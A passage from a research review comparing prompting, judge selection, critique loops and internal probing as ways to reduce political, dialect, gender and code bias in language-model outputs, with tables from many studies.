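| Baseline | 37.5 | 32.6 | 34.3 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| "Be fair with your output" | 36.6 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 38.1 |
| "You are an unbiased person" | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 37.5 |
| Count first | 36.7 | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 35.2 |
| Count first, step by step | 36.7 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 37.8 | 33.0 |

The request to be fair and the persona changed most scores by less than a point, and the request worsened the score of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction to count lowered the score by about three points in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and by five in Llama 3.1 70B with step-by-step reasoning, but it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by three points. In one example that Huang, Fayek and Zhang examined, the 8B model skipped the count and went straight to describing the products, while the 70B model counted as instructed.

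They conclude that counting works best in larger models. On product reviews, however, the basic counting prompt lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini by about four points and slightly raised those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A model may need to follow instructions well to benefit from counting, but its size alone does not predict whether it will benefit.

The study's other three measures add little on political tweets. One of them rated 66.67 per cent of the summaries unfair in most conditions, which is exactly the share of tweet sets with a 75/25 split. The scoring method seems to have counted nearly every summary as evenly split, so summaries of even sets were rated fair and summaries of uneven sets unfair, whatever the prompt.

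A second measure, the average shortfall, also fits this explanation. In a half-and-half summary of a 75/25 set, the larger side is 25 points short and the smaller side is not short at all, for an average of 12.5. A third of the sets were even and would have no shortfall, so the overall average would be two-thirds of 12.5, or about 8.3, which is close to the published figures of 8.4 to 8.9.

When Huang, Fayek and Zhang put the true counts of differing opinions in the prompt, the summaries were fairer than with any other prompt they tested. Part of the problem was therefore that the models lacked these counts or did not work them out. A user with labelled sources can supply the counts, but someone pasting in a few news articles usually can't.

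### Listing the events first

Opinions are harder to count in news than in reviews because an article rarely holds just one. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, had the model analyse events instead. Before writing a summary, the model identified the events in each article, how they were connected (for example, which caused which), which ones several articles reported and what moral judgement each description carried. The researchers call the result an event relation graph.

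In their example, three articles report that a US court refused to reinstate President Trump's travel ban. All three mention the request for reinstatement. Only the right-leaning article reports the vice-president's promise to use "all legal means" to protect Americans, and only the left-leaning one says Trump is challenging the constitutional checks on presidential power. The graph records a favourable judgement for the first description and an unfavourable one for the second. A writer can use this information to build the summary around the shared events and recognise the rest as one side's account.

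The test covered 307 news events from the NeuS dataset. Each event has one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article, plus a neutral summary written by an expert. The polarisation score measures one-sided information and the arousal score measures emotional wording, so lower is better for both. The last column gives the overlap with the expert's summary.

| Model and prompt | Polarisation | Arousal | Overlap with expert (ROUGE-L) |
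|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, baseline | 77.3 | 5.52 | 26.1 |
| with one example | 44.3 | 4.08 | 28.1 |
| with event graph | 32.4 | 3.62 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4, baseline | 75.9 | 5.34 | 26.3 |
| with event graph | 31.8 | 3.60 | 30.8 |

These are the largest improvements from a prompt in any of the five studies. The polarisation score fell by 58 per cent in both models, and the summaries became more like the expert's. With prompting, GPT-4 did almost as well as a 7B Llama 2 model that Lei and Huang trained on the expert summaries, which scored 30.3 without the graph.

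However, a single example, made up of three articles and their neutral summary with no analysis of events, produced about three-quarters of the gain in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of the baseline's poor score may therefore be due to a prompt that did not make clear what kind of summary the researchers wanted. Lei and Huang did not test the example on GPT-4, so the table does not show how much the graph would add beyond the example in that model.

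Human raters did not check this improvement. They read only summaries that GPT-4 wrote without the graph. The summaries they read that did use the graph all came from models that the researchers had trained. The raters found less bias in those, which is encouraging but does not test prompting alone.

### When the documents themselves are one-sided

FairNews and NeuS always supply all three leanings, but a chatbot that searches for its own material may find only one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt, so any imbalance in the search results reaches the model. Yang, Dong and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether an instruction can correct for this imbalance (*Factual Yet One-Sided*, 2026).

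The researchers used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. They added between two and seven documents per topic, all in favour or all against, to a collection of about 52,000. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that the sources supported every verifiable claim. With seven added per topic, the additions made up 18.9 per cent of the documents that argued about a topic.

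Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question in three to five sentences, using the five best matches. GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as in favour (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the stance score is the average of these labels. Without correction, the answers leaned toward the added documents at every level, and they leaned further as more documents were added.

The balance instruction warned that the documents might be unbalanced and told the model to "weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly". The researchers compared this instruction with changing which documents the model received. A small classifier labelled the stance of each search result, and the software gave the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral.

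| Added documents | No correction | Instruction only | Balanced documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favour, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone removed between 31 and 44 per cent of the lean when the added documents were in favour, but only about 10 per cent when they were against. The 10 per cent reduction could be due to chance, since Yang, Dong and colleagues give no margins of error for the instruction alone. Balancing the documents removed between 59 and 88 per cent.

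Adding the instruction to balanced documents moved the score toward "against" in every test, including those at the two lower levels. The instruction may make the model a little less willing to endorse any proposal, as well as more even-handed. That reluctance would help when the documents are too favourable and partly cancel the benefit when they are too critical, which may explain the difference between the two directions.

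The prompt required the model to use only the documents and never to say that they were insufficient, so the model could not supply missing arguments from its training or warn the reader that the search had found only one side. A product that allowed either might gain more from the balance instruction. The stance score is also an average, so 100 one-sided answers in favour and 100 one-sided answers against would score zero.

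Balancing the documents can fail when the classifier mislabels them. For one question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled them as opposed to the machines, probably because of their negative language. The software then chose them to represent the opposing side, so the model received four documents in favour and none against.

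Yang, Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. All four leaned toward the added documents, and the combined method reduced this lean in all four. The researchers did not test the instruction alone on these models, so its effect on other model families is unknown.

### Why the results differ

As percentages of the baseline, the effects look like this. The scores measure different things, so only the large differences mean much.

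| Addition to the prompt | Models | Change in the unfairness score |
|---|---|---|
| "Be fair with your output" (tweets) | five GPT and Llama models | −2% to +6% |
| A definition of fairness | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% to −8% |
| Count the opinions first (tweets) | five GPT and Llama models | −8% to +9% |
| A warning about unbalanced documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | −8% to −44% |
| One example of a neutral summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −43% |
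| List and compare the events first | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | −58% |

A general request for fairness helped least. Prompts that gave the model specific material to use, such as an example, a list of events or the true counts, helped much more, and so did better documents.

The source-label prompt on FairNews seems to contradict this, since it was the most detailed of the four and its effects on the political mix were still inconsistent. But a publisher's leaning describes the outlet rather than the text. Unlike the event list, the label "left" doesn't show the model which sentences are slanted, which claims the other articles dispute or which ones everyone accepts. Length and detail may matter less than whether the added material describes what is in the sources.

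The task probably matters too. Three leanings are harder to balance than two, and a model can recognise a complaint about a chair more easily than a left-leaning account of a court ruling. Huang, Fayek and Zhang found that summaries of reviews were fairer than summaries of political tweets on all their measures.

The choice of measure may explain even more of the disagreement. Prompts improved tone fairly reliably. Neutralisation improved in most models on FairNews, and emotional wording fell by about a third on NeuS. The FairNews scores for the mix of views, Equal Fairness and Ratio Fairness, were inconsistent, but they depend on the political classifier, which is unreliable on short texts. Its errors could easily make a real improvement look like a mixed result, so the inconsistent scores are weak evidence that the prompts failed.

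Testing the event-list prompt on FairNews alongside the four prompts that Huang and colleagues tested would remove most of these differences. Both datasets group news articles by the same three leanings, so the experiment would take little work. It would need human raters as well as classifiers. It would also need current models, because only the retrieval study, out of the five, used a model from the past year.

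## Tests in which a second model picks or corrects the text

Using a second model to judge or criticize text has produced results as uneven as those from prompts. The second model works on a finished draft, where it can identify a loaded verb or a missing name. That ought to make faults easier to remove than with a prompt, which is given before the first model has written anything.

### Picking one summary per event on FairNews

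Huang and colleagues tested judge selection on FairNews in addition to the four prompts. The largest model in each family chose among the summaries models in its family had written with the baseline prompt. For each pair of summaries, it read the source articles, wrote an explanation, and named a winner or declared a tie. Qwen models had written five summaries per event, so the judge made ten comparisons for each event.

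| Family | Judge | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27B | Ratio Fairness better, most other measures worse |
| Llama 3 | 70B | Equal Fairness better, the rest about the same |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72B | almost no change |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the Gemma judge was too small to follow its instructions. They give its size as 32B in this argument, but the correct figure is 27B, as stated in their appendix and list of limitations. Size explains little, though, because the Qwen judge was the largest of the three and changed almost nothing. With only one judge per family, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the judge's size from the effect of the quality of the drafts it chose from.

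The drafts may explain more. They came from models of very different sizes, so selection often replaced one model's summary with another model's. The chart of results calls its reference line only "baseline models", but Huang and colleagues say earlier that they will use the medium-sized models for comparison. If they did so here, one can work out what a judge that picked at random would have achieved. It would have scored the average of its family:

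| | Neutralisation | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness | Entity Coverage | Entity Sentiment Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.103 | 0.287 |
| Random Gemma draft | 0.439 | 0.546 | 0.473 | 0.089 | 0.308 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.441 | 0.590 | 0.413 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| Random Llama draft | 0.417 | 0.594 | 0.445 | 0.073 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.411 | 0.553 | 0.470 | 0.093 | 0.282 |
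| Random Qwen draft | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.475 | 0.084 | 0.297 |

(Higher is better for Neutralisation and Entity Coverage, and lower is better for the rest.)

Picking summaries at random would have improved Gemma's Ratio Fairness and worsened its other four scores, which is close to what happened. It would have changed Qwen's scores very little, as the Qwen judge did. Random picking would have made all five of Llama's scores slightly worse, so only the Llama judge seems to have done better than chance. Gemma 3 12B was already the best model in its family on four of the five measures, so picking at random would usually have replaced its summary with a worse one. The Gemma judge's results therefore don't show that it misunderstood anything.

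Researchers would have to compare a judge model's choices with random choices from the same drafts to measure what the judge adds. Choosing among drafts from several models can produce fairer summaries than always using the best single model, but only if different models write the fairest summary for different events and the judge can identify which summary is fairest.

The judge's task was also hard because it had to turn five criteria into one verdict. In the Gemma family, for example, the model that was best on most measures was worst on Ratio Fairness. The criteria did not include factual accuracy, although the pools included very small models.

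### Picking the best of nine drafts from one model

The comparison is cleaner when one model writes all the drafts, because they then differ only by chance and a single draft is a proper baseline. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) describes such a test on political opinion articles. The task was to summarise what one side thinks about a topic, for example what left-leaning writers say about Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. This is only part of writing a balanced summary, but it is an important part, because a summary can't be fair to a side whose arguments it omits or distorts.

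They measured coverage, the share of the articles' main points that appear in the summary, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's points that the articles support. If the articles contain four points and the summary contains three, two of which are in the articles, coverage is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 and faithfulness is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67.

Ri and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write nine drafts of each summary. Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from another family, scored every draft for coverage and faithfulness, and the software kept the one with the highest score. They compared this with two kinds of revision. In Self-Refine, the model criticised and rewrote its own summary three times. In a debate, three copies of the model read one another's summaries and updated their own over three rounds. Human annotators then marked which points each summary included.

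| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.347 | 0.642 |
| Self-Refine | 0.382 | 0.625 |
| Debate | 0.375 | 0.634 |
| Best of nine drafts | 0.410 | 0.673 |

Selection did best on both measures. Revision also added main points, but slightly more of the revised text had no support in the articles. The gains were modest in absolute terms, with the average summary covering 1.5 of the articles' main points, up from 1.3, and still leaving out 2.9.

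The scorer here was about half the size of the Gemma judge on FairNews, which counts against the idea that the Gemma judge was too small. Any of several other differences between the experiments could explain why selection worked better here. Ri and colleagues had more drafts to choose from, none of them from a weaker model, and their scorer answered two concrete questions rather than five partly conflicting ones.

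Writing nine drafts and giving each two scores takes 27 model calls, compared with 15 for the five Qwen drafts on FairNews and seven for three rounds of Self-Refine. Ri and colleagues got even better results by training the model on its own best-scored drafts, but that changes its weights.

### Adding a critic: the dialect test

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) studied whether models judge people by their dialect. They compared a critique-and-revise loop with two kinds of prompt on the same inputs. They used 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. One pair was "I am exhausted after working all day" and "I be tired as hell after workin all day".

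They put each sentence into eight tasks. The model had to:

- choose three adjectives for the writer from a short list that included "brilliant" and "lazy"
- choose adjectives from a longer list
- say whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor
- suggest three jobs for the writer
- decide whether to trust the writer with an important task
- decide whether the writer was likely to get into trouble
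- suggest three names for the writer
- infer the writer's social and educational background.

Three models did the tasks under four conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the task. The persona prompt described "an unbiased linguistic analyst" and included an instruction to ignore dialect and stereotypes. The reasoning prompt had the model check, step by step, whether its answer depended on what the person said or on how they said it. In the fourth condition, one call to a model produced an answer, a second criticised any stereotyped or unsupported inference, and a third rewrote the answer. A separate judge model scored each of the 2,880 final answers from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased.

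Under the baseline prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 described 10 of the 15 dialect writers as lazy, compared with 3 of the 15 writers of standard English. It assigned the job of janitor to 14 of the dialect writers and 8 of the standard English writers. Llama 3.2 rated only 7 dialect writers as trustworthy, compared with 11 writers of standard English.

The table gives the average bias scores. The gap is the score for dialect minus the score for standard English.

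| Model | Condition | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Baseline | 4.21 | 6.24 | 2.03 |
| | Persona prompt | 2.67 | 3.34 | 0.67 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 1.59 | 2.27 | 0.68 |
| | Critic and reviser | 2.33 | 2.71 | **0.38** |
| Llama 3.2 | Baseline | 2.33 | 3.52 | 1.19 |
| | Persona prompt | 2.08 | 3.55 | 1.47 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 1.89 | 3.84 | 1.95 |
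| | Critic and reviser | 1.26 | 1.77 | **0.51** |
| Phi-4 Mini | Baseline | 1.83 | 2.08 | 0.25 |
| | Persona prompt | 1.63 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 1.29 | 1.59 | 0.30 |
| | Critic and reviser | 1.22 | 1.18 | **−0.04** |

The critic gave the smallest gap in all three models, while both prompts increased bias in Llama 3.2. The persona prompt lowered Llama's score for standard English but barely changed its score for dialect, so the gap grew because only writers of standard English benefited. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama treated dialect writers worse than before, trusting 2 of the 15, compared with 14 of the 15 writers of standard English. On Claude Haiku, both prompts cut the gap by two-thirds, partly because the model refused some of the tasks when it reasoned first.

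Not all of these differences are reliable. If each average covers 120 scores (15 sentences in eight tasks), the published spread of the scores implies a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points for each difference. The fall from 2.03 to 0.38 on Claude Haiku and the difference between reasoning and the critic on Llama are both much larger than that. The critic's lead over the persona prompt on Claude Haiku and the differences on Phi-4 Mini are not clearly larger than the error. The real uncertainty is greater than these estimates, because the 120 scores come from only 15 sentences. Ullasci and colleagues call the study exploratory and its results directional.

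The pairs are also not perfectly matched. "Tired as hell" is stronger language than "exhausted" in any dialect. In another pair, both versions contain "ain't" and differ only in whether "doing" has its final g.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because the critic looked for stereotyped inferences and the judge model then scored the answers for much the same thing. For the two prompts, Ullasci and colleagues also report how many writers got each job or were trusted, which anyone can check without a judge. For the critic, they describe changes in these numbers only in general terms. They credit the critique itself with the improvement, but they did not test a second draft written without a critique.

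### A critic for stories about men and women

The same kind of loop helped much less in a larger test. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) gave 1,440 prompts to six models that accept both images and text. Each prompt described a situation involving a man and a woman, such as two teammates who disagree before a presentation. The model wrote a profile of each character and then a story.

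Eight measures compared the man with the woman. They included the share of the profile's traits about warmth rather than competence, the number of emotion words linked to each character, which of the two had higher status, and which was the main character. A score of zero means there was no average difference between men and women.

Xu and Wang tried a structured prompt that asked for both characters to make decisions, show a range of emotions and have strengths and weaknesses. They also tried a loop in which a critic checked the story against four yes-or-no questions on similar points. If any answer was no, the critic suggested a small edit and the writer revised the story, for up to three rounds. The table shows the size of the gap between men and women on two of the measures, ignoring direction.

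| Model | Warmth: baseline | Prompt | Loop | Emotion words: baseline | Prompt | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.58 | 6.09 | 6.20 | 3.17 | 1.45 | 2.67 |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 7.28 | 6.83 | 6.93 | 3.03 | unclear | 4.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.28 | 7.45 | 7.15 | 3.01 | 3.76 | 4.04 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 7.87 | 5.26 | 5.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.86 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 4.57 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
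| GPT-4o | 3.86 | 3.98 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.85 |

(For Phi-4 with the prompt, the printed score for emotion words does not match the printed change.)

The loop narrowed the warmth gap in all six models, but most of the gap remained. In four of them, it widened the gap in emotion words. The critic checked, among other things, whether both characters showed varied emotions. If the writing model responds by adding feelings to the story and gives more of them to the woman, the gap in emotion words grows.

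Across all eight measures and six models, the prompt reduced the gap in 31 of 48 cases and the loop in 33, a very small improvement given that the loop can take seven calls to a model and the prompt takes one. On Gemini, the prompt left the smaller gap on four measures and the loop on the other four. This gives little support to Xu and Wang's suggestion that the loop suits models that respond less well to a single prompt, Gemini above all.

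The loop may have done better in the dialect test because the faults there were visible in a single answer. For example, a critic can object to "lazy" when it appears next to a sentence about long working hours. In the stories, all six models made the woman the main character more often than the man. That choice isn't a fault in any one story, so a critic that reads one story at a time can't detect the pattern.

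### Loops for generated code

Bias is easier to check in a computer program than in prose, because a tester can change a loan applicant's sex and see whether the program's decision changes. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) used this kind of test in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*. After GPT-4o wrote a decision program, software ran it on a dataset of people, changed one personal detail and calculated the percentage of people whose result changed. A second model received the program and this percentage. If it judged the program biased, it gave its reasons and a third model rewrote the code. The process ran for up to five rounds.

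Chen and colleagues tested this loop and three kinds of prompt, and concluded that bias remained prevalent after all four. A measured score therefore doesn't guarantee a fair result. One weakness is that the second model decides when to stop, so the loop can end while the percentage is still high.

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, reduced bias with a loop that used no test scores. One model first read the task and listed the details that the decision required, such as income, and the program was not supposed to use any others. After GPT-3.5 wrote the program, a reviewer checked it against the list and a repairer rewrote it, for up to three rounds. Compared with a single model writing alone, this cut the rate of biased programs by 65.1 per cent. The programs' accuracy in using the right details also rose from 75.8 to 84.0 per cent.

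General requests for fairness failed in the same study. A prompt to reason step by step and "ensure fairness" raised the share of biased programs from 60.6 to 72.7 per cent in GPT-3.5. Adding a fair-minded persona to that prompt raised it from 36.3 to 48.8 per cent in Claude 3 Haiku. When Rabbi and colleagues gave fairness instructions to every model in a team, the code was more biased than without them.

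The list is the most likely reason for the difference, because it turned a vague question about fairness into a simple check. A news summary can't be checked as strictly, but a model could list each side's main claims before writing, much as Lei and Huang had models list events. A critic could then check the draft against the list. In the Reyes example, a list that included Lee Park's warning about layoffs would have immediately shown that the draft left it out.

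### How many rounds help

Only Ri and colleagues tested a long series of rounds, running Self-Refine for 2 to 18 rounds and scoring the results automatically. Coverage kept rising, but faithfulness did not. Adding more participants to the debate had the same effect. This would make sense if the critic's feedback keeps listing missing content, since the writer can always add something, whether or not the articles support it.

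For stereotyped wording, there may be little left to gain after the first round, as Furniturewala and colleagues' second round of self-correction suggested.

The loops by Xu and Wang and by Rabbi and colleagues stop as soon as the critic finds no fault. This saves model calls, but the number of rounds then depends on the critic, which may be so lenient that it approves the first draft or so strict that it never approves any. On this evidence, one or two rounds followed by a check against the sources is a reasonable default, though nobody has tested longer loops on political balance.

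### Errors that judge models make

Selection and revision are limited by how well the second model judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured seven errors in three recent models and tested two ways of correcting them. The first adds a warning about the error to the judge's prompt. The second has the judge review its own verdict for that error and then decide again.

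The table shows three of the seven errors. The order figure is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The length and false authority figures are the percentage of verdicts that were correct when the wrong answer was longer or cited invented research, respectively.

| Judge model | Error | No correction | Warning first | Critique afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
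| Claude Opus 4.6 | Order | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
| | Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| | False authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Order | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| | Length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| | False authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Order | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| | Length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| | False authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

The critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and error, all except order in gpt-oss-120b. A warning worked better than the critique against false authority. Of the 106 such cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong at first, the warning fixed 62 and the critique fixed 28. The model often recognised that a citation was fake but still decided that its verdict had been unbiased.

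The prompt for the judge on FairNews included a warning of this kind, an instruction to ignore the order and length of the summaries. In Yin and colleagues' tests, warnings had little effect on either error. Shuffling the drafts, as Huang and colleagues did, stops order from favouring any one model, but individual verdicts remain partly random. If a judge changes 16 per cent of its verdicts when the order changes, as Gemma 4 did, then about one of the six comparisons among four drafts depends on which draft came first. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie would remove most of this noise, but would require twice as many judgements.

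These tests mostly used questions with a correct answer. A choice between two summaries of a political dispute often has no correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether a critique improved the verdict or just changed it.

A judge may favour text it wrote itself (self-preference). Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from another model. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two cases, so the model was not simply sticking to its own decisions. But this doesn't show whether a judge prefers its own writing. That is the risk on FairNews, where each judge had written one of the drafts. Huang and colleagues could test for it by giving the same drafts to judges from the other two families.

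None of these studies measured whether a judge favours one party. A judge with a political lean may rate text that shares its lean as neutral. By the political classifier's labels, the Gemma judge's own summaries leaned further right than any other model's. If those labels are correct, Gemma would be a poor judge of balance. A simple test would give the judge two summaries, one favouring each party, then swap the parties' names in both and repeat the comparison. If a neutral judge first chose the summary favouring one party, it should then choose the summary favouring the other.

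**Agreement with people.** Ri and colleagues built 370 summaries with known coverage and faithfulness and had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model score them. Its scores correlated at about 0.7 with the true values on both measures. When ranking two summaries of the same articles, however, it chose the one with better coverage in 74 per cent of cases but the more faithful one in only 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A judge's scores can therefore correlate well with faithfulness across a collection even if the judge is barely better than guessing at choosing the more faithful of two drafts. The model's five-point scale may be one cause, since similar drafts will often get the same score.

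Xu and Wang had four people label 100 stories and compared the majority label with the labels from two judge models. The judges' labels matched the majority's in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the question. But the two judges' labels sometimes showed bias in opposite directions. In stories by Qwen 2.5 3B, men had higher status more often according to one judge, and women did according to the other. In stories by GPT-4o, women had higher status more often according to both, but the difference was 13 per cent with one judge and 25 per cent with the other.

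### When similar models write, correct and score

Language models learn from overlapping text and share some tendencies, such as underrating certain stereotypes, as Le Jeune and colleagues found. This creates a problem when one model writes the text, a similar one acts as critic and corrects it, and a third scores it. If none of them detects a certain slant, the critic leaves it in and the score doesn't reflect it. The score may even rise because the critic has removed other slanted words. For example, if all three models treat "claimed" as a neutral verb, the critic could remove "brilliant" and "stubbornly" but leave "claimed" next to one senator's name, and the scorer could then rate the text as balanced.

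The opposite error is also possible. Feedback from the critic may lead the writer to produce whatever a model rates as fair, such as cautious phrases and a sentence for each side, without making the text fairer to a reader. Using a larger model for all three jobs would not help with either error.

The evidence partly fits this worry. The dialect test used a judge model for scoring and found a clear advantage for the critic. On FairNews, where classifiers scored the text, judge selection achieved little. Xu and Wang scored five of their eight measures with word lists and other simple software, and their loop was hardly better than a prompt. But these studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern could be a coincidence. Rabbi and colleagues' result also doesn't fit the pattern, because they measured bias by running the programs and their loop still cut bias by almost two-thirds.

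Ri and colleagues did the most to avoid the problem. One model family wrote the drafts, another chose among them, and models from outside both families scored the results. People then checked the summaries against the articles. The advantage of selection held at every step. The dialect test would need the same checks to show how much of the critic's advantage is real. It has only 15 pairs of sentences, so a few people, including speakers of African American English, could quickly rate the answers without knowing which condition had produced them.

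## Evidence from inside the model and from changing the model

The tests described so far scored what models wrote or chose, so they cannot show whether an instruction changes how a model represents a group or a politician, or only the words in its final output. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can read and alter the numbers inside the model as it runs.

### Reading a direction inside the model

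A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers then update in turn. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, so an activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this space. For example, activations for toxic text point slightly more in one direction than activations for polite text do.

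A probe measures how closely an activation aligns with such a direction. To build one, researchers can run the model on toxic and harmless comments and train a simple classifier to tell the activations apart. The classifier's weights give the direction. They then measure the cosine similarity between this direction and new activations, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. Comparing the results with and without a balance instruction shows how far the instruction has moved the model's internal state.

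### Whether self-correction is superficial

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Mistral 7B in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*. They used ambiguous BBQ questions, Winogender, and RealToxicity, a set of sentence openings that often lead models to write offensive text. They repeated the instruction for five rounds on the questions and ten on the model's continuations of the openings. Accuracy on the questions peaked after one round, while the continuations kept getting less toxic for several rounds.

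The model's internal readings changed much less. The toxicity readings measured distance from the non-toxic direction, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means unrelated. In the later layers, they ranged only from about 0.98 at best to 1.03 at worst. The researchers also examined attention, which carries information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which are thought to hold much of a model's stored knowledge, separately. On the questions, repeated instructions made the attention readings less biased, but from the second round on, the feed-forward readings were more biased than with no instruction.

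Liu and colleagues therefore propose that self-correction is superficial, meaning that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to an acceptable answer without removing the underlying bias. They found a similar pattern in the texts. In one, the footballer Hope Solo is suspended for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". When told to remove toxicity, the model kept the phrase and added that many people found it insensitive and that Solo had apologised.

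This example is weaker than it looks, because the phrase is a quotation and was the reason for the suspension, so an accurate news report would keep it. The added apology is more worrying, because the first version didn't mention one.

The small gap in the readings is also hard to interpret. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016, positive or negative, so a shift of 0.05 is not obviously negligible. The researchers also built the bias probe from statements that repeat a question's wording with the stereotyped group filled in, so the probe may respond partly to the question itself, which stays in the prompt whatever the instruction. When they put the correct answer into the instruction, accuracy reached 100 per cent, but the bias reading did not disappear.

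A classifier could predict whether a second instruction would fix an answer that the first got wrong, based on the difference between the readings for the two instructions. Its accuracy was 88 to 98 per cent, depending on the type of bias. A developer could use the classifier to compare wordings without testing each one at length.

### Feedback from outside

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the same group studied critique-and-revise loops in Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a larger DeepSeek model as the critic. The table gives some of Mistral's results after the last round. The first three rows show the percentage of correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, and the last row shows a toxicity score, where lower is better.

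| Test | Baseline | Instruction | Instruction and reasoning | Critic | Critic and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58.6 | 87.0 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Disability | 69.4 | 88.1 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Religion | 89.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Toxicity | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The critic beat the plain instruction on all 12 tests in the study. The toxicity result is better evidence than the BBQ results. On BBQ, the right answer never varies, so the critic's feedback can easily hint at it, whereas the toxicity test has no single right answer.

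The claim that self-correction is not innate rests mainly on tests of whether the model can recognize bias and toxicity. For four of six kinds of bias, Mistral was worse at naming the stereotyped group in a question when the prompt included the self-correction exchange. In another test, the model had to pick the less toxic of two of its own drafts. It picked correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity.

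"Innate" is a strong word for what these results show, because a model may be able to write politely without being good at comparing drafts. The narrower finding still matters for selecting a judge, because a model that revises drafts well will not necessarily choose well between them.

The researchers also found that models that wrote out their reasoning relied more on that reasoning than on the critic's feedback. This may be why adding reasoning to the critic raised the toxicity score from 0.022 to 0.029. If so, deleting the writer's earlier reasoning before asking for a revision might make the loop work better, but the study did not test this.

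### Why repeated correction settles down

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that when a model revises its text repeatedly, the changes usually stop. They tested Zephyr 7B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, on four text tasks and GPT-4 on two tasks with images. Performance typically settled after one round on multiple-choice questions and after about six when the task was to make text less toxic.

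Their explanation has four steps:

1. The instruction activates a "moral concept" in the model, which a probe can detect.
2. Repeating the instruction keeps the concept active, and its strength levels off.
3. The active concept makes the model less uncertain. For texts, the researchers measured uncertainty by how much the meaning varied when the model answered the same prompt several times.
4. Once the model is less uncertain, its answers vary less from round to round, so the score stops changing.

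They express the link between concept and output as a sum over two concepts *c*, one moral and one immoral, for an input *x* and an output *y*:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) × p(c | x)

Suppose an acceptable answer has a probability of 0.9 under the moral concept and 0.3 under the immoral one. If the two concepts are equally likely, its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If an instruction raises the moral concept's probability to 0.9, the overall probability becomes 0.84. The formula is a general rule of probability that holds for any two categories, so it does not show that models work this way.

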